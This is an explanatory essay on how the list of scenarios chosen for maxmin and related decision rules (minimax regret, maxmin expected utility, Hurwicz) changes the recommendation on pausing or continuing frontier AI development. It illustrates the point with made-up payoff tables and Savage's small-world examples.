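# How the choice of scenarios decides what maxmin recommends on the pace of AI

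## Maxmin, scenarios and the choice of AI pace

Maxmin, also written maximin, is a rule for choosing between actions when their consequences are uncertain. It picks the action whose worst possible consequence is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it tempting in arguments about advanced AI, where serious people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten. But it does need a list of possible scenarios, and its advice on how fast to develop AI depends heavily on that list.

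### The decision and the disputed odds

The decision is whether governments and companies should pause, slow or continue the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day and their successors. The question became pressing in 2026, as AI companies started to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which in turn designs a better one. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. The statement does not call for a pause. Common Dreams reported in September on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause development until guardrails exist and ban superintelligence. The Trump administration has mostly resisted such measures. Axios'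 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official who said "We can't pause," arguing that China would not.

Disagreement about the odds of disaster widens the argument. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, so this is an insider's estimate, though Irving disclaims any precision. The number reflects several basic debates that are still open, and that Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course.

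The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a broader question in a 2023 survey, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Unlike Irving's figure, theirs covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, which may account for some of the gap with Irving. The mean is well above the median because a minority of the researchers already gave very high numbers. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is at the opposite end from Irving. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that present systems come nowhere near self-sustaining improvement, and calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

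Track records have not settled who is right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people, including experts in the subject and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

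The problem may be more basic than the numbers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we do not yet even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

### The rule and its terms

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines a person who is thinking of going to the beach. Buchak scores the trip 2 in cold weather (unpleasant), 3 in warm weather (okay) and 6 in hot weather (great). Suppose the person could instead visit a museum, which would score 2.5 in any weather.

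The beach and the museum are the *policies*, the options open to the chooser. The weather is the *state*, a possible condition of the world that the chooser does not control. A policy and a state together produce an *outcome*, such as an afternoon of shivering on the sand, and the *payoff* is a number that measures how good that outcome is. The *outcome space* is all the states and outcomes that the analysis allows for, which here means three kinds of weather and what each would bring. A policy's *floor* is the payoff of its worst outcome in that space. Decision theorists usually call the floor the security level, as Sniedovich does in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule.

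| Policy | Cold | Warm | Hot | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Museum | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Write u(policy, state) for the payoff of a policy in a state. Then:

floor(policy) = minimum over states of u(policy, state)

Maxmin picks the policy with the highest worst-case score. Here that is the museum, by 2.5 to 2. The half-point difference in cold weather decides the choice, and the great time on offer in hot weather has no effect on it.

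Maxmin judges each policy by its own worst state, which can differ from one policy to another. People often paraphrase the rule as "assume the worst", which is close but suggests a single worst state for all policies. Sniedovich's web page *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* gives an example with two states and three decisions. The first decision yields 7 or 5, the second 4 or 8, and the third 9 or 1. Maxmin picks the first because its worst result, 5, is the highest of the three. Yet someone certain of the first state would choose the third decision, and someone certain of the second state would choose the second. With AI, the worst state for proceeding may be one in which nobody can control the systems, while the worst state for pausing may be one in which a pandemic arrives that capable AI would have stopped. Maxmin would then compare the result of proceeding in the uncontrollable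 case with the result of pausing in the pandemic case.

The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced maxmin into statistics, in work from 1939 to 1950, as a way to choose a procedure without knowing which hypothesis is true. According to Sniedovich, Wald's only stated reason was that it is reasonable to minimize the largest risk under such severe uncertainty. Others recast the idea as a game in which the chooser moves first and a hostile Nature replies with the worst state. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that Nature has no motive to hurt anybody. In Arrow's example, one action yields 100 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and a second action yields 1 under both. Maxmin recommends the second action, which looks absurd if the numbers are dollars but less absurd if 0 stands for the end of civilization.

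John Rawls brought the rule into political philosophy in 1971. His version tells people to "rank alternatives by their worst possible outcomes" and adopt the one whose worst outcome is best. He thought of it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and faces alternatives with outcomes that "one can hardly accept". AI fits the second condition badly because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating its worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

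Two other decision rules are closely related to maxmin. Maxmin expected utility, to which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis in 1989, still uses probabilities but allows several rival sets of them. It picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff (the average payoff, weighted by probability) across those sets is highest. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy in each state, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

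### Two reasons to reason from the worst case

Officials may use maxmin because they have no other way to decide. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can put probabilities on outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), where they can name the outcomes but not the probabilities. Sunstein uses AI as one example, doubting that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. A regulator in that position can still ask which option has the least bad worst case. Sunstein adds that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually place a danger within some band, say above 1% and below 5%. The AI estimates above range more widely, from 10% to 60%.

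But people can also give special weight to bad outcomes when they know the probabilities. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity-aversion, where people who lack sharp probabilities decide as if the unfavourable ones were true, from risk-avoidance, where people give more weight to worse outcomes however sharp the probabilities are.

The beach example shows the difference between ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. With a 20% chance of cold, 40% of warm and 40% of hot, the expected payoff of the trip is 4. If forecasters disagree, the gloomiest might give 30%, 50% and 20%, for an expected payoff of 3.3, and the sunniest 10%, 30% and 60%, for 4.7. A fully ambiguity-averse person values the trip at 3.3, as maxmin expected utility does. A risk-avoidant person may fully accept the original forecast and still value the trip at less than 4.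 In Buchak's calculation, this person starts from the 2 points that are certain. Warm weather or better, which has a probability of 0.8, would add 1 point, and hot weather, with a probability of 0.4, would add 3 more. Someone who cares most about the worse outcomes gives these improvements less weight than their probabilities, say 0.64 and 0.16, which makes the trip worth 3.12.

Either motive leads to maxmin if it is strong enough. If the set of forecasts is wide enough to include one in which cold is certain, the lowest expected payoff falls to 2. If the possible improvements get no weight at all, the value is again 2, the worst payoff. But the two motives face different objections. Economists complained that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow Rawls's rule, since it means rejecting any gain, however likely, that would lower the worst payoff at all. Sunstein replies that this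 complaint assumes probabilities, and there are none under Knightian uncertainty. His reply works when the motive for maxmin is ambiguity, but not when someone has the probabilities and still ignores the good outcomes.

The distinction would matter for AI policy if forecasters came to agree on, say, a 10% chance of extinction. Their agreement would remove the reason for caution based on ambiguity, but not for caution based on risk-avoidance. Buchak thinks that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's principle of justice and the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a serious enough threat justifies precautions before the evidence is complete. Risk-avoidance also comes in degrees. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak recommends giving extra weight to a policy's worse consequences and some weight to its better ones, so that the drawbacks of precaution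 still count.

### The list of outcomes

All of these calculations start from a list of states that somebody has written down. In Sniedovich's formula the minimum runs over the scenarios "under consideration", and an example in the same tutorial can show how much the result depends on which scenarios those are. A public facility can have one of five levels of protection from natural disasters, which cost from nothing to $12 million. There are five scenarios, each at least as damaging as the one before. Including damage, "Very High" protection costs $12 million in every scenario. "High" protection costs $6 million in the first four and $13 million in the fifth, so the worst-case rule leads to "Very High".

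Without the fifth scenario, maxmin recommends "High" protection, with a worst case of $6 million. Without the fourth as well, it recommends "Medium" protection, with a worst case of $3 million. The recommendation changes only because the list of scenarios does, since the cost and damage figures stay the same and the scenarios were never given probabilities.

Expected payoffs also depend on which scenarios are listed, but less so, since an unlikely scenario counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose the weekend trip also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire at the museum, with a payoff of −50. The museum's expected payoff falls only from 2.5 to about 2.45, but its worst payoff drops to −50, so maxmin now recommends the beach. The fire may be too unlikely to belong on the list, but deciding that takes a judgement about probability, which maxmin was meant to avoid.

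The museum was the cautious choice until someone thought of the fire, and a pause in AI development can likewise seem cautious until someone considers disasters from other sources. Irving's 50% and the survey's 5% both concern disasters that come from AI. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to forecast separately the chance of a catastrophe that AI directly causes and the chance of one from any source. An analyst who lists only AI disasters and one who also lists wars and pandemics can both apply maxmin and reach different advice. Both have reduced the real problem to what Savage called a small world. Sniedovich says that an analyst who examines only a corner of the possible states must justify omitting the rest. Maxmin does not supply that justification, because it takes the list of outcomes as given.

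## One pause-or-proceed table under three lists of risks

A small table can reproduce much of the disagreement over pausing AI. Its payoffs are made up for illustration. A score of 100 means people soon get safe advanced AI, and 0 means a catastrophe kills everyone. A score of 60 means people survive a long pause but go without the benefits of advanced AI in the meantime.

### Maxmin under each list

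Suppose an analyst lists only dangers that come from AI. This is an AI-only frame, and it has two states.

| Policy | AI controllable | AI uncontrollable | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Maxmin recommends the pause because its worst payoff is 60, while the worst payoff from proceeding is 0. As in Arrow's example, it would do so even if the pause were worth only 1. With the figures in the table, someone who maximized expected payoff would pause only if the chance of uncontrollable AI were above 40%.

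Real analyses can look much like this table. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the choice heads of government would face over a treaty to stop work that brings superintelligence closer. If they wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, their countries may forgo economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that do not sign or comply. A missed medical benefit could be the vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and a lost military position could lead to war, but the analysis does not extend to those outcomes.

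Another analyst might assume that AI will be controllable, and worry about a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that capable AI would prevent. In this non-AI frame, the states differ only in whether such a catastrophe threatens during the pause.

| Policy | No background threat | Background threat | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin now recommends proceeding, by 100 to 0. So would any sensible rule, because proceeding does better in both states. Decision theorists say that proceeding *dominates* pausing, and nearly all of them agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. But the pause looks dominated only because the analyst left out the state in which it does better. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that an unrealistically short list of states makes some options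 look dominated when they are not. The AI-only frame is less extreme, because neither policy dominates there and the case for pausing depends on using maxmin or a similar rule.

An all-risks frame combines the two questions, which gives four states.

| Policy | Controllable, no threat | Controllable, threat | Uncontrollable, no threat | Uncontrollable, threat | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
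| Pause | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With the longer list, both floors are 0, so maxmin no longer favors pausing and ranks the two options equally. Refinements of maxmin can break such ties by looking beyond the worst outcome.

Proceeding wins outright only if the analyst makes a further assumption, such as that a catastrophe during the delay would be worse than an AI catastrophe. Someone might assume this because they believe that AI systems that replaced humanity would have some value of their own, whereas a pandemic would leave nothing behind. If the delay catastrophe scores −10, proceeding wins by 0 to −10. But the opposite assumption is at least as easy to defend. Most wars and pandemics would leave survivors who could rebuild, and if that is worth even 5 points, pausing wins by 5 to 0. In both cases the recommendation depends entirely on which disaster is rated worse, and the 40-point difference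 between a safe future with AI and a safe future without it has no effect.

The score of 60 also covers many different futures, and an analyst who scored them separately might find that the worst falls below 60.

### Using sets of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility, unlike plain maxmin, takes the size of a risk into account. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper for their 1989 article, starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but people aren't told how many there are of each. They can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many have no preference between the colours but, for either colour, would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

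No single probability fits these choices, because a person who prefers urn A for both colours would have to think that black and red each have less than a 50% chance in urn B, although the two chances must add up to 100%. The choices do fit a set of probabilities in which the share of black balls in urn B ranges from 40% to 60%, since the lowest expected winnings from either bet on that urn are then $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

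Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet five conditions behaves as if using this rule with some set of probabilities. Most of the conditions are standard, such as preferring an option that does better in every state. The distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who is indifferent between two options consider a mixture of them at least as good as either, because the mixture can hedge. The theorem takes the states as given and does not specify which probabilities ought to be in the set.

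To apply the rule to a pause, let:

- p be the highest credible probability that AI kills everyone if development proceeds now;
- r be the highest credible probability that AI kills everyone if development resumes after a pause;
- q be the highest credible probability that a fatal catastrophe which AI would have averted strikes during the pause.

Score survival as 1 and extinction as 0, so that a policy's expected payoff is simply the probability of survival. Proceeding has only the AI risk to survive, since by assumption AI would avert the other catastrophe. Pausing requires people to survive both the delay and the AI that follows it. If the two risks are independent, their survival probabilities multiply:

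lowest expected payoff of proceeding = 1 − p

lowest expected payoff of pausing = (1 − q)(1 − r)

Proceeding wins when 1 − p is greater than (1 − q)(1 − r). Dividing both sides by 1 − r and rearranging gives the condition:

q > 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − r)

With p = 0.20 and r = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.80/0.95, about 0.158. So even if a pause could cut the worst credible AI risk from 20% to 5%, the rule would recommend proceeding whenever the worst credible risk from the delay exceeded about 15.8%.

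| p | r | Value of q above which proceeding wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.158 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.474 |

The threshold depends mostly on how much the pause reduces the AI risk. A pause that reduced it from 20% to only 15% would lose to a delay risk of about 6%, and a pause that didn't reduce it would lose to any delay risk.

A risk of 15.8% is large for a short pause. At 1% a year, it would take about 17 years to accumulate, and at 0.1% a year, about 172. Only catastrophes that AI would have averted count toward q, so using the full risk of nuclear war or a pandemic would overstate it.

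The result depends little on the assumption that the two risks are independent. If the analyst knew nothing about how they were related, the worst case for pausing would be that they never occur in the same scenario, because their probabilities would then add. The threshold would become p − r, or 0.15 in the main example.

Scoring every survival as 1 affects the result much more. It treats survival after a pause as just as good as survival with AI now, whereas the tables above score it 40 points lower. If survival is worth 100 with AI now and 95 after a pause, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.158 to about 0.114. If survival after a pause is worth less than about 84, pausing loses even when q is zero. At the original 60, it loses by 57 to 80. So someone who accepts a 20% upper bound on AI risk can favour a pause under this rule only if they think the delay itself does fairly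 little harm.

The worst estimate for one policy may not be the worst for the other. Suppose one forecaster worries mainly about AI and another mainly about other risks, and the three letters now stand for each forecaster's own best estimates.

| Forecaster's main worry | p | r | q | Survival if proceeding | Survival if pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.931 |
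| Other dangers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.960 | 0.792 |

Proceeding has its lowest expected payoff, 0.800, under the forecaster who fears AI, and pausing has its lowest, 0.792, under the forecaster who fears other dangers. Maxmin expected utility therefore favors proceeding, by less than one percentage point. Adding blends of the two forecasts would not change this, because their expected payoffs lie in between. But pausing would win if the second forecaster lowered q from 0.20 to 0.18, and it would win easily if the analyst dismissed that forecaster.

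The earlier frames are special cases of the same calculation. An analyst who lists only AI disasters sets q to zero, so pausing wins whenever it reduces the AI risk at all. An analyst who assumes AI is controllable sets p and r to zero, so proceeding wins whenever q is positive. Between these extremes, the recommendation of maxmin expected utility depends on how high each catastrophe's probability could credibly be, rather than on whether the catastrophe is on the list. This is an improvement because a very small risk now has a very small effect, but it also requires judgments about disputed probabilities, which maxmin was attractive for avoiding.

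### Regret, evidence and the menu of policies

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, uses "loss" for the shortfall that minimax regret measures, because "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion".

Savage objects that maxmin ignores evidence about how likely each state is. Suppose a person is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 whether or not the old one is sound. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and causes an injury worth −10 if it is not. Under maxmin, the person should throw the old ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because a defect is still possible and still the worst case.

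The AI-only frame has the same feature. Suppose that safety tests give the wrong answer one time in ten, whether AI is controllable or not, and consider a policy of proceeding only if the tests come out well. Its expected payoff is 96 if AI is controllable and 54 if it is not. Because 54 is less than the 60 from pausing outright, maxmin recommends the pause whatever the tests would show. Testing has regrets of 4 and 6, far below the largest regret from either original policy, so minimax regret recommends it. Supporters of pausing until safety research has made progress may therefore find Savage's rule closer to their view than maxmin, since it lets the results of that research affect the decision. In the all-risks frame, however, a background catastrophe might strike while the tests are running. If they take as long as the pause would, the largest regret from testing rises to 100.

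With only the two original policies, the regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Controllable, no threat | Controllable, threat | Uncontrollable, no threat | Uncontrollable, threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pause | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The AI-only frame contains just the two columns without a threat. The largest regrets there are 60 for proceeding and 40 for pausing, so the rule recommends a pause. In the full table they are 60 and 100, so it recommends proceeding. The added states raise only the largest regret from pausing, because in one of them pausing loses everything that AI would have saved.

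The result for the all-risks frame holds for any value of a safe pause below 100, but the result for the AI-only frame is more fragile. If a safe pause were worth 40 instead of 60, the regrets would be 40 for proceeding and 60 for pausing, so minimax regret would recommend proceeding instead of pausing. Maxmin would recommend the pause at either value.

Minimax regret also depends on which policies are available. The AI-only frame could also include a policy of accelerating, which brings the benefits sooner if AI is controllable and the disaster sooner if it is not.

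| Policy | AI controllable | AI uncontrollable | Largest regret without accelerating | Largest regret with accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Accelerate | 130 | −20 | – | 80 |

Adding the option to accelerate raises the best achievable payoff in the controllable state from 100 to 130, which increases the regret from pausing there from 40 to 70. Proceeding then has the smallest maximum regret, so the advice changes from pausing to proceeding even though nobody chooses to accelerate. Anyone who wanted that change could produce it by proposing a reckless option.

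The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to Savage's rule. Savage illustrates it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, a duck will do instead of a chicken or a ham. Plain maxmin avoids the problem because a policy's floor does not depend on which other policies are available. Savage accepted that a rule that behaves this way cannot be identifying the best option, but he defended it as a rule of thumb. He thought it most acceptable when the largest loss it allows is small compared with what other serious options risk, which usually happens when people can easily observe before they act. A largest regret of 60 on a scale of 100 is not small, so by that standard the rule only weakly supports proceeding in the all-risks frame.

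The odd behaviour makes more sense for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. Savage reinterpreted the rule for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities, as a jury might. Each member's opinion takes the place of a state, and the group picks the policy whose largest loss in any member's opinion is smallest. Of the two forecasters above, the one worried about AI thinks proceeding lowers the probability of survival by 0.131, while the other thinks pausing lowers it by 0.168. The group rule therefore recommends proceeding.

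Savage called this version "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion counts the same however many people hold it. One forecaster who puts q at 0.20 has as much influence as a thousand who put it at 0.02. Members might lie about their estimates to steer the result. Somebody also has to decide whose opinions are reasonable enough to include, which creates another dispute about a list, this time of people.

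Splitting the choice between pausing and proceeding can reduce the largest regret further. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) considers a planner choosing between two medical treatments without knowing which is better. Maxmin gives everyone the same treatment, while minimax regret divides the patients in proportions that depend on how badly each choice could turn out. Manski's formula applied to the AI payoffs would put 40% on proceeding in the AI-only frame and 62.5% in the all-risks frame, with largest regrets of 24 and 37.5. Dividing patients is a sensible way to diversify, but splitting works much less well for a danger that everyone shares. If 40% of AI companies proceed and their systems prove uncontrollable, the people at the other 60% die too. Governments could choose by lottery instead, but after the draw they would face the full risk of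 the policy drawn.

### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that, unlike maxmin, also counts good outcomes. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with weight a on the best. In the AI-only frame, proceeding scores 100a and pausing scores 60, so the rule recommends a pause unless a is above 0.6. In the all-risks frame, proceeding scores 100a and pausing scores 60a, so any positive weight on the best payoff breaks the maxmin tie in favour of proceeding.

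A fairly pessimistic person with a = 0.3 would therefore pause under one list, where pausing scores 60 and proceeding 30, but proceed under the other, where proceeding scores 30 and pausing 18. The choice changes only because adding background catastrophes to the list lowers the worst payoff of pausing from 60 to 0.

Payoffs between an option's best and worst do not affect its ranking. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reconstructs a theorem of Hurwicz's, later tidied up with Kenneth Arrow, that derives this result from modest assumptions. Suppose that preferences are consistent and respect a weak form of dominance, that it does not matter which state yields which payoff, and that merging two states changes nothing if each option has the same payoff in both. Then two options with the same best and worst payoffs must be equally good. An analyst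 could add any number of moderate scenarios to the AI table without affecting the result, but a single new extreme could reverse it.

The same idea works with sets of probabilities. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* to study how a planner should spread protection against disasters such as earthquakes. Their rule gives weight α to the lowest expected payoff over the set and 1 − α to the highest. This time α is the weight on the worst case, so α = 1 gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. For the two forecasters above, the rule favours proceeding at every value of α. Without the forecaster worried about other dangers, it favours pausing at every value. The recommendation in this example therefore depends on which forecasters the chooser listens to, not on how cautious the chooser is.

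| Rule | AI-only frame | Non-AI frame | All-risks frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Pause | Proceed | Tie |
| Maxmin expected utility, counting only survival | Pause if r is below p | Proceed if q is above 0 | Depends on p, q and r |
| Minimax regret, two policies | Pause | Proceed | Proceed |
| Best–worst average, a = 0.3 | Pause | Proceed | Proceed |

Changing the rule changes how the recommendation depends on the list, but the recommendation still depends on it. Under maxmin, a catastrophe can decide the recommendation just by being on the list. Under maxmin expected utility, the upper bound on its probability also matters, while under minimax regret the other available policies also matter. Dominitz and Manski note more generally that the choice "can vary markedly" with the states the chooser admits, even if the available options, the payoffs and the rule stay the same. An advocate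 of pausing and an advocate of proceeding could agree on any row of this table and still disagree about what to do.

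## Savage's car purchase and the problem of small worlds

The score of 60 for a pause summarizes years of history in one number. Every decision table simplifies in this way, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage asked when it is safe to do so. His examples were an omelet, a picnic and a car.

### Looking before leaping

In the omelet example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The problem has two states (good and rotten) and three acts, so it fits in a table with six cells.

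The table leaves things out, and Savage's answer is to enlarge it. If you don't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, there are four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet. If a ruined omelet would force a further decision about breakfast, "break into bowl" should become several acts, such as breaking the egg and having toast if the omelet is ruined, or breaking it and taking the family to a restaurant if the omelet is ruined.

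Savage's proverb for this approach is "Look before you leap". The person chooses one plan in advance that covers every contingency. Taken to its limit, this would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life, in minute detail, against every way the world might be. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do anything remotely like it, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess.

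The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage takes this to mean attacking one simple problem at a time, by artificially confining attention to a world so small that looking before leaping becomes possible. Somebody has to choose that small world, but Savage writes, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds," and adds that it may be a matter of judgment and experience. He takes some comfort from the fact that people get a lot of practice at this and mostly agree. They may agree about problems like making an omelet, but the people who argue about AI start from lists of risks as different as the three in the previous section.

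### What "convertible" stands for

Later in the book, Savage describes Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible, each for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats this as a choice between three enjoyments, each of them certain.

But the convertible is fragile, and Jones would accept that only if he gets the long vacation he hopes to take somewhere warm and scenic. He will wish he had kept the money if someone in the family falls ill, but he will be glad to have bought almost anything durable if inflation is high. The consequence "convertible" is therefore a gamble over all the lives Jones might lead as its owner. Savage concludes that a true consequence, one with no uncertainty left in it, is an idealization that people may never get close to.

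His construction of a small world starts from this observation. It has four steps:

1. Start with the grand world, in which each state settles everything that matters to Jones and each act has a definite payoff in each state.
2. Sort the grand-world states into groups that do not overlap. Each group is one small-world state. If Jones holds a lottery ticket, "the ticket wins" groups together every grand-world state in which it wins, whatever happens to his health or to prices.
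3. Pick a few grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, and treat them as outcomes.
4. Define a small-world act as a rule that attaches one of these outcomes to each small-world state. A lottery ticket is such a rule, since it gives Jones a car if one group of states occurs and nothing if another does.

A small-world act assigns an outcome to each group of grand-world states. The act's real worth in a given grand-world state is the payoff, in that state, of the outcome assigned to the state's group.

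Some invented payoffs make this concrete. Suppose that only the vacation matters, and that Jones gives it a 40% chance.

| Prize | Vacation (40%) | No vacation (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Sedan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small-world table would leave out the vacation and list a payoff of 6.4 for the convertible and 6 for the sedan. Someone maximizing expected payoff would buy the convertible using either table. Maxmin also recommends the convertible in the small world, but once the table includes the vacation, it recommends the sedan, whose worst payoff is 6 compared with the convertible's 4.

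### Consistent choices and wrong probabilities

Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if Jones's choices inside it fit expected-utility theory with the same probabilities he holds in the grand world, and the utility of each small-world outcome equals its expected utility in the grand world. In a *pseudo-microcosm*, his choices satisfy all the theory's postulates, so they look perfectly rational, but the probabilities they imply may be wrong.

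Suppose a friend offers Jones a choice between two bets. One pays a convertible if he gets his vacation, and the other pays a convertible if he doesn't. The first has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the second 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so Jones takes the first. An analyst who thinks of the convertible as a fixed prize will conclude that Jones considers the vacation more likely than not. Savage's formula gives the exact size of the mistake:

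apparent probability = true probability × (average gain from the prize in that state) / (average gain overall)

For the vacation this is 0.4 × 10/6.4 = 0.625. Jones seems to give it a 62.5% chance when he really gives it 40%. If the prize were the sedan, which is worth 6 either way, the formula would return the correct 40%.

A pseudo-microcosm is therefore a true microcosm only if the average advantage of one prize over another is the same in every small-world state. Savage found it "somewhat surprising" that the payoffs need no such condition. The grand-world averages always work as small-world utilities, so any error is in the probabilities.

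An ordinary lottery is safe because the numbers drawn have no bearing on how much Jones would enjoy a car. Savage thought that a pseudo-microcosm would rarely mislead people, but he could not find a practical test for one, since checking the condition seemed to require "taking the grand world much too seriously".

The problem is more likely to arise with AI. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. A working shutdown system would be worth 40 points in that case and 5 points otherwise. If one system works only on AI that is hard to control, and another works only on AI that is easy to control, the official will prefer the first, because its expected value is 8 points and the second's is 4. An analyst who assumes that a working shutdown system is worth the same in both cases will infer from this 8-to-4 ratio that the official puts the chance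 of hard-to-control AI at two-thirds. Anyone who infers a company's beliefs about AI risk from the precautions it buys can make the same mistake.

### Splitting the paused world

Expected utility can be applied to a small world because it averages over outcomes. Replacing one outcome with several more detailed ones doesn't change a policy's expected payoff, provided that the original score was the probability-weighted average of the detailed scores.

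The "paused world" that scored 60 might consist of a 75% chance of a peaceful pause worth 80 and a 25% chance of a war or pandemic that kills everyone, worth 0. The average is still 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60, but the floor falls from 60 to 0. Whoever wrote down 60 had already allowed for the war and the pandemic, so splitting the scenario adds no new danger to the analysis.

"AI succeeds" can be split in the same way. Someone might use perfectly controllable AI to fight a war that kills everyone, so the score of 100 might be the average of an 80% chance of 125 and a 20% chance of 0. The worst score is then 0 instead of 100. When AI was assumed to be always controllable, maxmin favored proceeding by 100 to 0. After this split, it is indifferent.

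Lumping outcomes together matters as much as splitting them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is uncontrollable, and that the same choice is described in three ways.

| Description | Proceed | Pause | Maxmin | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome per policy | 70 | 60 | Proceed | 70 and 60 |
| Split by whether AI is controllable | 100 or 0 | 60 | Pause | 70 and 60 |
| Paused world split too | 100 or 0 | 80 or 0 | Tie | 70 and 60 |

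Maxmin recommends proceeding in the first row, pausing in the second and neither in the third, although nobody has changed their mind about any probability or payoff. Minimax regret also changes its recommendation. It recommends pausing in the second row, as it did in the AI-only frame, but proceeding in the third. There the largest regret from proceeding is 80, while the largest from pausing is 100, which occurs if AI would have prevented the war or pandemic.

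A defender of maxmin can reply that the mistake was to score the paused world by its average. If analysts score each lumped scenario by its worst outcome, splitting it doesn't change what maxmin recommends, because the lowest of the separate minimums is the overall minimum. On this view, the paused world should have scored 0 from the start.

This reply is mathematically correct, but it makes the small world useless as a simplification. To label a lump, the analyst has to know the worst grand-world state it contains. Almost any description of the next twenty years contains some path to disaster, so nearly every label would be 0. Overlooking a danger distorts an average much less, as with the museum fire.

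Maxmin expected utility is less sensitive to grouping than plain maxmin, but grouping can still change what it recommends. In one version of the previous section's example with two forecasters, pausing wins because the forecaster worried about other dangers puts the delay risk at 18%. The lowest chance of survival is then 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.812 with a pause and 0.800 with proceeding.

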